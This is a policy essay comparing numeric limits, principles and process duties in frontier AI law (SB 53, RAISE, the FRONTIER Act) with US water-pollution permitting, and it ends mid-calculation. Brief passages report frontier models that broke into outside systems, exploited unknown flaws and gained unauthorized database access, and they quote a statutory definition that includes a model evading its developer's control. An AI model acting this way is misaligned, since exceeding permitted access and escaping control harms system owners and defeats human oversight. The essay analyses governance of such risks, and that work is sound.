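# Numeric limits, principles and process duties in frontier AI safety law: evidence from environmental standards

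## What numeric limits, principles and process duties are

Frontier AI safety law is meant to prevent the most capable general-purpose AI models from causing large-scale harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon. It imposes duties on frontier developers, the companies that train those models. The field is only a few years old, and its lawmakers must decide what kind of duty to write, as environmental lawmakers have done for more than fifty years.

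A numeric limit is a measured value that a company must not exceed. A principle, or general duty of care, is an open-ended duty, such as taking reasonable care, and what it requires becomes clear only case by case. A process duty requires a company to take certain steps, such as assessing risks, writing and following a plan or reporting accidents, whatever the result.

### One mill, five obligations

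Suppose a paper mill discharges waste water into a river (the figures in this example are invented). The government wants to reduce one pollutant in the river, and it can write the mill's obligation in five ways.

An ambient standard sets a target for the river itself, such as no more than 2 milligrams of the pollutant per litre wherever the water is sampled. It describes what people downstream care about, but it doesn't specify what any particular mill must do.

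It can limit the discharge instead, say to 30 milligrams per litre at the end of the mill's pipe. This is a numeric limit in the ordinary sense, and the mill may choose how to meet it. But the limit does not guarantee a clean river. If the mill's waste water makes up a twentieth of the river's flow, a discharge of exactly 30 milligrams per litre adds 1.5 milligrams to each litre of river water. If a second mill discharges the same amount, the two together add 3 milligrams per litre, which breaks the river's standard although neither mill has broken its own limit.

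The regulator can order the mill to install a specific filter. An inspector then only has to check that the filter is installed, and if it is, the mill has complied even if its water is still polluted. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash describe discharge limits and required devices as the two traditional tools of environmental regulators.

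A regulator can order a mill to study where its pollution comes from, write a plan for reducing it and follow the plan. This is a process duty. The regulator can also tell the mill to take reasonable care not to pollute the river. This is a principle, and an inspector or a court decides later whether the mill took reasonable care.

The same five forms carry over to AI:

| Form | The mill | An AI counterpart |
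|---|---|---|
| Ambient standard | The river stays below 2 milligrams per litre | AI-assisted attacks on a country's hospitals stay below a set number a year, counting every developer's models |
| Numeric limit | The discharge stays below 30 milligrams per litre | In a fixed test, a model gives usable help with at most 1 in 10,000 requests for weapon-making instructions |
| Named device | The mill installs a particular filter | The developer trains its models on machines with no internet connection |
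| Process duty | The mill writes and follows a pollution plan | The developer writes and follows a safety framework, a document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk |
| Principle | The mill takes reasonable care not to pollute | The developer takes reasonable care that its models do not cause a catastrophe |

Some of these counterparts exist already. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is a plan the company wrote to satisfy both a California statute and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes the company practice of training without internet access, along with a system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. The 35 seconds is a numeric limit, but OpenAI set it for itself, and it limits the time taken to stop the output rather than the amount of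 harm.

The ambient standard is the hardest to picture, since someone would have to count harm across every developer's models. But AI has a problem much like that of the two mills. Many developers judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds compared with some baseline, which is sometimes a competitor's model. Each model can pass its own comparison, yet *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that with shifting baselines total risk can rise without anyone noticing.

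The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* sorts commands by whether they prescribe an action or a result, and by whether they target one link in the chain leading to harm or the harm as a whole. A requirement to use a named filter prescribes an action at one link, while a discharge limit prescribes a result there. A duty to plan prescribes an action aimed at the harm as a whole. General duties to achieve a safe result also target the harm as a whole, such as the US requirement that employers keep workplaces free from recognized hazards.

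The ambient standard doesn't fit naturally in this grid, because a target for the river binds nobody in particular until someone divides it among the mills. Reasonable care fits only loosely. A mill that took every sensible precaution and still had a spill has met a duty of care but broken a duty to prevent spills.

The forms are also less distinct in practice. The Mercatus Center cites a US court's example from 1988, in which a standard requiring that a driver can see in the dark differs little from one requiring that the car have lights. Likewise, if only one filter on the market can get the mill's discharge below 30 milligrams, the discharge limit in effect requires the mill to use that filter. A "technology-based limit" in pollution law, despite its name, is a number that the regulator derives from what good existing equipment achieves, not an order to buy that equipment.

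### Triggers and limits

AI law and company policy already contain many numbers. Most are triggers, which are easy to mistake for limits. A trigger determines whom a law covers or when a duty starts, but doesn't set how safe anything has to be. A company that exceeds a trigger takes on more duties but hasn't broken the law, as it would have by exceeding a limit.

Even careful writers confuse triggers with limits. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a set value and gives whoever exceeds it more regulatory scrutiny. That definition describes a trigger, but the report's examples from other fields include both a trigger and a limit, each set at 100. Under a programme of the US Clean Air Act, a chemical plant that could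 emit 100 tons a year of a regulated pollutant needs a permit, and can go on emitting once it has one. Under US product-safety law, the accessible parts of a children's product may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead, and the maker cannot lawfully sell a product that exceeds this.

In OpenAI's governance framework, severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. These thresholds determine which risks the framework covers. They look like limits on harm, but they don't imply that smaller harms are acceptable.

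Some writers have noticed the shortage of true limits. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports an argument that a capability threshold alone will not stop an AI system from running out of control, and that developers need a separate "safe operating limit". But the proposed limit has five dimensions, including "Society" and "Ethics", and it is hard to see how an inspector would measure a system against them.

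### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

AI policy uses three kinds of threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the clearest account of how they differ.

A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that training must exceed before a law covers the model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the developer then takes on extra duties. Developers can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, which is a large practical advantage. But compute is a crude indicator of danger, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination.

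A capability threshold is a level of tested ability at which a developer must add stronger safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one of Anthropic's, which is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This threshold contains no number, and the evaluation found only one of Anthropic's thresholds, on the automation of AI research, fairly precise in quantitative terms. Even for that threshold, Anthropic had not indicated how it would measure the quantity.

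Capability thresholds are triggers too, though some also block release until a condition is met. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks, and at the "Critical" level it must also have safeguards in place during development. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had become its first model to reach Critical, in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The designation required OpenAI to put stronger safeguards around the model but did not forbid it. By then the company was already rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*,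 so the company can change these levels.

A risk threshold is a stated probability and severity of harm that someone treats as the maximum acceptable. The standard example comes from US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In Koessler and colleagues' illustration, an AI threshold might be that a system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing X amount of damage by more than Y percentage points.

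X and Y remain blank. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, frontier developers still mostly rely on capability thresholds as a proxy. OpenAI reports in its governance framework that it estimates both the severity and the probability of several kinds of harm, but its rules for accepting a risk set no maximum probability.

Compute serves as a proxy for capability, which in turn serves as a proxy for risk. Thresholds closer to risk track what matters more directly but are harder to measure. Koessler and colleagues therefore propose starting from risk. A company or regulator first decides how much added chance of, say, a biological attack is tolerable. It then maps the ways a model's help could lead to deaths and estimates the level of capability at which the added chance would exceed the tolerable amount. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company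 uses for day-to-day decisions. This method depends on estimating how capability affects risk, and the researchers call such estimates highly unreliable at present, so they want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them.

Readers of older company documents should know that OpenAI once called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds", although they contained no probabilities.

### From rules to principles

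A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, while "drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle with the same purpose. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) treats the two as ends of a spectrum. Its AI examples include "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", which is close to pure principle. A requirement to test every model for dangerous capabilities before release is more specific, and a requirement to run those tests by a prescribed protocol is more specific still.

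Supporters of rules usually argue that a company knows in advance what the law allows and an inspector can check compliance cheaply. The usual argument for principles is that they still make sense as technology changes and can be adapted to the facts of each case.

Each requirement in a legal regime has its own place on this spectrum and can move along it. US nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements and shifted towards principles from the 1990s, after those requirements had proved burdensome and had not prevented the Three Mile Island accident. For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues recommend mostly the opposite, starting with principles under close supervision and adding rules as good practice becomes clear. Their recommendation assumes, among other things, that the risks are poorly understood and that regulators know less than developers do. A reader who rejects those assumptions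 has reason to want more rules sooner.

One law can mix the forms. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a proposal for the United Kingdom, suggests using training compute to decide which models face stricter requirements, and writing those requirements as principles. A single duty can also combine numeric limits with a principle, as in the UK nuclear industry. There, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those limits, the operator must bring the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which typically means spending more on safety until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

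Courts need a standard of comparison to apply a principle. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that courts judge a person's reasonable care against how other people would be expected to perform, and argues that judges have no such comparison for a decision an AI system makes by itself. A duty on the developer avoids part of this difficulty, because people at a company still decide whether to train or release a model. Even so, a court could compare the developer with only a handful of rivals.

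Sources disagree about where process duties belong on the spectrum. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish them from older kinds of rules because they direct a firm to plan towards a public goal but leave it flexibility in how to reach it. Schuett and colleagues note that some scholars treat such regulation as roughly synonymous with principle-based regulation. The National Academies disagree, because a duty to plan prescribes how managers must manage. How specific a duty is, though, is probably a separate question from whether it governs process. "Describe how you manage catastrophic risk" and "report an incident within a fixed number of days" are both process duties, but the second is as precise as a speed limit.

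### Four tests

Whether a form of rule suits a hazard depends on measurability, gaming, enforcement cost and revision. Measurability is whether anyone, preferably someone outside the company, can measure the hazard itself or only a stand-in for it. Anyone with a sample of the mill's discharge can have a laboratory measure it directly.

Gaming means complying with the words of a duty while leaving the harm in place. *Rule Design* (Coglianese, 2024) warns of it for two of the mill's five obligations, the discharge limit and the duty to write a plan. A firm may meet the limit while evading its purpose, or write the plan only as a formality, which inspectors call "pencil-whipping".

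Enforcement cost covers the staff, skill and time a regulator needs to check whether a company has complied. An inspector can see in a minute whether a filter is installed, but judging whether a plan is adequate takes someone who understands the plant.

Revision means changing a standard after the relevant facts change. Facts about AI change quickly, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that any threshold for deciding which developers face audits be adjustable over time. Bommasani and colleagues want lawmakers to be able to replace the metric as well as the number.

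## What frontier AI laws require as of December 2026

The European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have passed laws that put safety duties on frontier developers. Congress has not, although several bills are circulating. These laws and bills use numbers mostly to define which models, companies and harms they cover, and they impose duties on the developers covered. None of them sets a maximum for the danger a model may pose.

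*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares nine frameworks as they stood in June 2026: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, the commitments that AI companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal from Anthropic. Under all nine, a developer would write a safety framework, assess a model's risks, reduce them, and publish the framework, at least in edited form. The nine differ in which companies, models and risks they cover. CSIS describes this as convergence on how to govern a model and divergence on what to govern. The shared elements are mostly duties, and the differences are mainly in numbers.

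Two federal bills fall outside that comparison. One is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. The other is a draft that Anthropic was circulating in Congress when Politico published it on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the draft's contents.

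| Law or bill | Status | Main numbers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Act adopted in 2024; signing the code is voluntary | 10<sup>25</sup> operations creates a presumption of systemic risk | Define risk tiers and acceptance criteria; assess and reduce risks; report incidents |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations; $500 million in annual revenue for the heavier duties; more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, for a catastrophe | Write, publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents; disclose any use of outside evaluators |
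| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Casualty and dollar figures for a catastrophe; 72 hours to report an incident | Much the same as California's |
| Illinois SB 315 | Approved in 2026 | Casualty and dollar figures for a catastrophe | Much the same, plus a mandatory outside audit |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Pending in House committees | 10<sup>26</sup> operations; revenue and spending tiers; casualty and dollar figures; 72 hours to report an incident | Reports, frameworks and audits; for the largest developers, assessment by licensed verifiers |
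| Anthropic's draft bill | Leaked October 2026; Anthropic is revising it | The same casualty and dollar figures, as a condition for blocking a model | Checks by evaluators who certify themselves |

### The laws already passed

The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of California's, so it covers more models. The EU can also designate a model below its threshold if the model poses a systemic risk. CSIS notes that the US bills focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, serious crimes that a model commits with little human control and, in most of the bills, loss of control over the model. The EU also covers large-scale manipulation, violations of rights and environmental harm, for which nobody has a casualty figure.

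A developer may sign the EU's code of practice to show that it meets the Act's duties. The code comes closer than any of the state laws to demanding a limit on risk, because a signatory has to sort each systemic risk into tiers and set criteria for deciding when the risk is acceptable. But the developer defines both the tiers and the criteria, much as if each paper mill proposed its own discharge limit. Two signatories could therefore, in principle, accept different levels of risk from equally capable models and both follow the code.

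California's SB 53 leaves even more to the developer. In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to implementing the law. The guide starts from an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench policies that don't work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the companies' claims.

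How strict California's law turns out to be depends on decisions the state makes as it implements it. Ziosi and colleagues write that these include which companies the policy should cover and how detailed a framework should be. The level of detail matters a great deal because one developer could publish a framework of general assurances and another a list of tests with pass marks, and the statute's basic duty to write a framework and follow it would apply to both.

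New York's RAISE Act follows the same plan, but it sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, whereas California varies the deadline by severity. The bill text on the New York State Senate's website requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and makes an office in the state's Department of Financial Services responsible for implementing the act. The FRONTIER Act uses the same string of verbs, so lawmakers have evidently been copying duties from one another.

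The three states differ most on whether developers must undergo outside evaluation. CSIS reports that RAISE originally required third-party evaluation but lost the requirement after fierce opposition, and that SB 53 gained the same requirement in July 2025 but lost it before passage. Both laws now require developers only to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois's SB 315, by contrast, requires an outside audit. A Michigan bill would do the same but is not close to passing.

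### Fifty casualties or a billion dollars

American bills define a catastrophe with similar figures. CSIS reports thresholds of more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage. The full definition in the FRONTIER Act shows why these figures, like those in OpenAI's framework, determine which risks count as catastrophic and do not cap harm.

Under that bill, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: provide help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person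 did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

This definition does not cap risk, because it neither makes the event itself unlawful nor sets the highest probability of it that a developer may accept. Its only reference to likelihood is "foreseeable and material", so a developer facing a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster and one facing a 1 in 10 chance may both have a catastrophic risk. If so, both must assess and manage it under their frameworks.

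Suppose a model contributes, in one of the ways the bill lists, to an accident that seriously injures 60 people. The developer must report the accident within 72 hours. If the developer does so, and had followed its framework and published honest reports, the injuries alone do not put it in breach of the bill's transparency and reporting section. Victims might still have a claim under general state law, which the bill preserves. By contrast, a toy that exceeds the lead limit for children's products is unlawful however careful the manufacturer was.

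The bill leaves harm below the threshold to other laws, though some of that harm could be large. If thieves used a model to steal $1 million from each of 2,000 businesses in separate attacks, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count toward the threshold, because the bill excludes lost equity value from its definition of property.

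### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes that draft as also covering topics outside safety, such as workforce development and AI literacy. The new bill mainly keeps the frontier rules and sorts developers into three tiers. It counts revenue and spending over the preceding 36 months, including those of affiliated companies.

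| Tier | Who is in it | What the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | A public report with each new model; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | A public safety framework; a yearly compliance audit; registration; regular summaries of risk from internal use |
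| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Ongoing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

Companies in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office, quotes co-sponsor Scott Franklin defending the spending tests as a way to leave smaller companies free to build. His argument is about cost and fairness. A company that spends $10 billion can afford a verifier, but its spending is only weak evidence that its models are more dangerous than those of a company that spent $9 billion.

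The two kinds of outside check differ more than the table suggests. An auditor of a large developer checks whether the company followed its own framework. A verifier of a very large developer also checks whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compares this to marking an essay, where it takes only a glance to confirm that a student answered the question but real work to judge the argument.

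### "Adequate" mitigation

The bill sets a standard for verifiers to use in judging a very large developer's risk mitigation. The mitigation is acceptable if it is adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of each.

This standard is a principle, and it is hard to apply. Suppose, with invented figures, that a verifier expects a model to bring $300 billion in benefits and sees a 1 in 50 chance that it will contribute to a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected loss is the chance times the cost, or $200 billion, so the model passes. If the expected benefits were only $100 billion, the same model with the same safeguards would fail. The standard therefore permits more danger from more useful models. British nuclear regulation avoids this by setting an upper limit on the risk of death that applies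 however much electricity a plant produces.

The bill does not prescribe this arithmetic. A verifier could give extra weight to disasters, and would have to decide whose benefits count, because the definition does not specify this. The verifier would also have to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and Koessler and colleagues consider such estimates too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision. Expected benefits are hardly easier to estimate, and a developer will be more optimistic about them than its critics are.

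Much therefore depends on the verifiers. To get a licence, an organisation must submit a plan setting out the benchmarks, metrics and methods it will use, and an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, must find every element adequate. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the verifier loses its independence, if technology makes its methods obsolete, or if models it verified turn out not to meet the standard (unless it had warned of the problem and the developer ignored the advice). These plans could introduce actual limits on measured hazards, although Congress would have written none, and the limits could differ from one verifier to the next.

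After an unfavourable report, a developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it has done or intends to do. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that response is adequate, and the Under Secretary receives the opinion with a summary of the findings. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) accurately describes the adequacy standard as the benchmark for the verifier's assessment. The bill's penalties for very large developers apply to failures such as not hiring a verifier, denying it access or misleading the government, but not to a bad assessment in itself. Regulations could later specify when corrective action becomes compulsory, but on its face the bill relies heavily on exposure to make a developer fix an inadequate safeguard.

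The Secretary of Commerce has a stronger power for emergencies, and may suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that finds such a risk must refer the matter within 72 hours. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal requires a new finding. The figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion also help define when the government may step in.

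Anthropic's draft uses the same figures for the same purpose but makes the power to block a model harder to use. According to Stanciuc, the Commerce Department would first have to petition a federal court and prove its case there. Evaluators would register with Commerce but would not need a licence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, objects that auditors would then compete to offer the least demanding check at the lowest price. This objection would be weaker if the law specified what auditors had to test and what result counted as a pass. When the standard is as open as "adequate", whoever chooses the auditor has considerable influence over the result, and even under the FRONTIER Act the developer chooses its verifier from those with a licence. Anthropic has told lawmakers that it will rewrite part of the draft, but the fault it has acknowledged is imprecise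 wording on the preemption of state law.

The FRONTIER Act may not pass in its present form. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows the bill before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the science committee, with no entry after its referral on 23 July. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. If it passed, it would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of statute the clause targets.

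### Where the pattern breaks

The laws do use numbers to limit one aspect of conduct, its timing. A developer that reports a critical safety incident on the fifth day has broken a 72-hour limit, and an official can prove it from the dates alone. These deadlines are true numeric limits, but like OpenAI's 35 seconds, they limit time rather than danger. The count also depends on a judgment, since under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the 72 hours begin when a developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred.

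Developers can also introduce numeric limits themselves. The FRONTIER Act requires a framework to identify the "risk thresholds" a company uses to judge whether a model has a dangerous capability (Koessler and colleagues would call these capability thresholds). Because the developer must comply with its framework, the government can enforce any precise figure in it, at least until the company revises it. A promise to stop work if a model gives usable weapons help in more than 1 in 10,000 tests is easier to break, and easier to prove broken, than a promise to take "appropriate measures", so a cautious company lawyer would probably prefer the vaguer promise. Regulators and verifiers can counter this by insisting on detail, and the bill requires the Under Secretary to issue minimum requirements for frameworks.

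At least one bill contained a more concrete command. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully. This "kill switch" provision resembled an order to install a particular filter. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes it, and CSIS found that the bills that became law were the moderate ones, which mirror what companies already do. The shortage of hard requirements therefore partly reflects what could pass, so it is weak evidence that nobody could write a workable one.

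### Principles first, or firmer requirements now

Schuett and colleagues offer a better reason than politics for keeping the early requirements general. They recommend starting with principles because the risks are poorly understood and regulators' knowledge is limited. They also assume that the risks change quickly, that many safety practices are still at an early stage, and that developers are better placed than regulators to invent new ones. If they are right, a detailed rule written today would probably make a mediocre practice mandatory, and companies would follow it instead of looking for a better one.

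They also argue that a principle works only if someone competent is watching how companies apply it, so they want close oversight from the beginning and an urgent effort to build regulators' expertise. The FRONTIER Act comes fairly close to this. Its adequacy standard is a principle, licensed verifiers supervise the largest developers, and the minimum requirements for frameworks could become more specific with each revision. SB 53 and RAISE give developers much of the flexibility that principles allow but with less supervision, since neither requires an outside audit.

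King defends the FRONTIER Act on similar grounds. King argues that technical criteria that suit today's models would become "at best quantitatively misguided", and that in time the model itself may be the wrong thing to regulate, because customers modify models after release. But King would also let a model count as a frontier model if it scored high enough on benchmarks that the Commerce Department chose and updated. So King objects mainly to Congress fixing technical numbers in a statute, and the objection might not apply to numbers set by an agency that could change them more easily.

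The case for firmer requirements grew stronger during 2026, as frontier models from several companies broke into outside systems. At a House hearing about these incidents on 2 December, Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit, told lawmakers that Congress should make companies test their most powerful models for dangerous cyber capabilities before release (Johnson, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, 2026). Plummer also asked for mandatory reporting of serious incidents and for enough access for independent evaluators to verify safeguards. ARI had earlier judged the FRONTIER Act better than the previous draft but still in need of major changes (ARI, *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026).

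Plummer's requests are firmer than a general duty of care, since a company either ran the test or did not. They are still process duties, because a requirement to test for cyber capabilities does not set a score above which a developer must withhold the model. A company could get an alarming result and release the model anyway unless another rule prohibited it. The SAFE AI Act, which three House members outlined in November, would also impose process duties. It would require developers to publish and enforce safety frameworks and to disclose their autonomous research, with civil penalties for violations.

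Others at the hearing doubted that new rules were the answer. Eric Burlison, a Republican representative, asked what use a regulation would be if it took two or three years to write and the technology had changed by then. Such a delay is a serious problem for a detailed technical standard but a smaller one for a broad duty, which Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, preferred. Chilson attributed the incidents to people who "designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials, set the objectives", and the law can require them to do that work with reasonable care.

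Chilson's account of the causes also supports the other side. If a few identifiable decisions led to the break-ins, a regulator could write rules for those decisions, such as who may issue credentials to a model under test and whether the test machine may reach the internet. Ziosi and colleagues observe that risks which were recently hypothetical are now documented, citing models that exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to databases. The assumption that nobody yet understands the risk is therefore weaker for containment during testing than it was when Schuett and colleagues wrote in 2024. It remains more plausible for hazards that have produced no comparable series of incidents.

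## How water-pollution law set discharge limits by number

From 1948 to 1972, US federal law regulated water polluters according to the condition of the river. Officials could often show that a river was polluted but could rarely prove who had polluted it. In 1972 Congress switched to permits that limit what comes out of each pipe, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to work out the numeric limits.

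### Tracing a dirty river to its polluter

Justice Samuel Alito recounted the early history in the Supreme Court's *City and County of San Francisco, California v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025). The Federal Water Pollution Control Act of 1948 left pollution control mainly to the states. It declared pollution of certain interstate waters a public nuisance, which the Attorney General could sue to stop. Amendments in 1965 required ambient water quality standards and allowed the government to sue whoever violated them.

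A lawsuit began with a river in poor condition, and officials then had to trace the pollution to its source. Suppose ten mills line a river, and a sample taken downstream contains 3 milligrams of a pollutant per litre where the standard is 2. The sample shows that the river is too dirty, but not whose waste is in it. If each mill contributes 0.3 milligrams per litre, any one of them can truthfully tell a court that the river would fail the standard even without its waste.

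The procedure was also slow. Before suing, federal officials had to hold a conference with the state agencies, allow six months for the state to act and then call a public hearing. The government had begun only one enforcement action under the Act before 1970, according to a Senate committee that Justice Amy Coney Barrett cited in her partial dissent from Alito's opinion.

Alito blamed this failure on the law's backward-looking design, which made liability depend on the state of the water. Barrett put more weight on the cumbersome procedure and on the government's inability to act until the pollution had happened, which let a company "pollute first and apologize later". If Barrett is right, a duty defined by results might work when backed by prompt penalties, but faster procedure would not have solved the problem of the ten mills if Alito is right.

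### Permits for every pipe

In 1972 Congress replaced the old law's entire text with what is now called the Clean Water Act. Under the Act, nobody may discharge a pollutant from a pipe or similar outlet into the waters it covers without a permit. EPA writes the permits or authorizes a state to do so.

A mill may now discharge only what its permit allows, whereas before it could discharge until the government proved that it had damaged the river. To prove a violation of a numeric limit, an official compares a sample from the pipe with the number in the permit. The mill takes most of these samples itself and must report the results. Private citizens can sue if the government does not.

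Liability is strict, so a mill that exceeds its limit has broken the law even if it took every precaution. The statute set civil penalties of up to $25,000 a day for each violation. In return, the law treats a mill that complies with its permit as complying with the Act, a protection lawyers call the permit shield. A company can therefore tell from its permit what it has to do, if the permit is specific.

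### A limit derived from well-run plants

Most permits start from technology-based limits, which EPA sets industry by industry. The method needs data from plants that already run good equipment well.

In an invented example, five mills use the same good treatment system, and their discharges average 7, 9, 10, 12 and 19 milligrams per litre over a year of samples. EPA typically uses the median plant's average, here 10, as the "long-term average", so that a single poor performer can't raise the figure.

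Discharges vary from day to day with the weather, the raw material and the state of the equipment, so a mill that averages 10 will exceed 10 on many days. EPA therefore sets the limit higher, multiplying the average by a variability factor that allows for normal variation at a well-run plant.

Calculating the factor requires an assumption about how the readings are distributed. Pollution readings can't fall below zero but occasionally spike, and a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the readings form a bell curve, fits this pattern well. The coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the average, measures the spread. EPA's *Technical Support Document for Water Quality-based Toxics Control* (1991) gives permit writers a default CV of 0.6 for plants with too few samples to calculate one.

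The CV fixes the width of the bell curve, σ:

σ² = ln(1 + CV²) = ln(1.36) ≈ 0.307, so σ ≈ 0.555

For the daily maximum, the agency wants a value that a well-run plant stays below 99% of the time. On a bell curve that point lies 2.326 standard deviations above the middle. Converting back from logarithms gives the factor:

daily factor = exp(2.326σ − σ²/2) = exp(1.290 − 0.154) ≈ 3.11

The formula includes the term σ²/2 because a few high readings pull the average of a lognormal distribution above its median. When the average is 10 milligrams per litre, the median is about 8.6. Multiplying the average by 3.11 gives a daily maximum of about 31 milligrams per litre.

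A monthly average varies less than a single day, since high and low readings partly cancel out. With four independent samples a month, the squared CV falls to a quarter of its former value, and the usual choice for a monthly limit is the 95th percentile, which lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle:

σ₄² = ln(1 + 0.36/4) = ln(1.09) ≈ 0.086, so σ₄ ≈ 0.294

monthly factor = exp(1.645σ₄ − σ₄²/2) = exp(0.483 − 0.043) ≈ 1.55

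The monthly limit is therefore about 15.5 milligrams per litre. (The calculation treats an average of four lognormal readings as lognormal too, which is an approximation.)

The monthly and daily limits catch different failures. A mill with very steady equipment could average 15, 50% more than the good plants, and still rarely approach the daily limit of 31. With a CV of 0.2, it would break the monthly limit about one month in three. The daily limit catches a mill that averages 10 over the month but releases a large amount of waste in one afternoon.

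A mill that performs exactly like the median plant will exceed the daily limit in about 1 sample in 100 and the monthly limit in about 1 month in 20. Liability is strict, so each exceedance is a violation, and a sensible operator aims for a lower average. If the mill lowers its average to 8 and its variability stays the same, the chance that a sample exceeds the daily limit falls to roughly 1 in 300.

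Some samples contain too little of a pollutant for the laboratory to detect, so there is no reading to take a logarithm of. EPA's *Modified Delta-Lognormal Distribution*, an appendix to one industry's proposed limits, uses a lognormal distribution adapted for such samples to estimate each plant's average and variability factor.

Officials have to judge which plants count as well run and which percentile to use. If EPA had chosen the 95th percentile for the daily limit, the same data would have produced a limit of 21 instead of 31. But once officials have made those choices, anyone with the data can repeat the calculation and dispute it.

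### A limit derived from the river

Regulators calculate technology-based limits without considering the river that receives the discharge, so a small stream below a large mill may stay dirty even if the mill meets its limits. For such cases the Act requires "any more stringent limitation" needed to meet the water quality standards, and regulators set this limit without regard to cost or to whether suitable equipment exists.

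The calculation is a mass balance, in which the amount of pollutant entering a stretch of river equals the amount in the mixed water just below. Suppose that in dry weather, when the river has the least water to dilute the waste, 9 litres of river water flow past the mill for every litre the mill discharges. Upstream of the mill, the river already carries 1.2 milligrams of the pollutant per litre, and the standard is 2.

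After mixing there are 10 litres, which may contain 20 milligrams in all. The river brings 9 × 1.2 = 10.8 milligrams. That leaves 9.2 milligrams for the mill's one litre. In general terms, with C for concentration and Q for flow:

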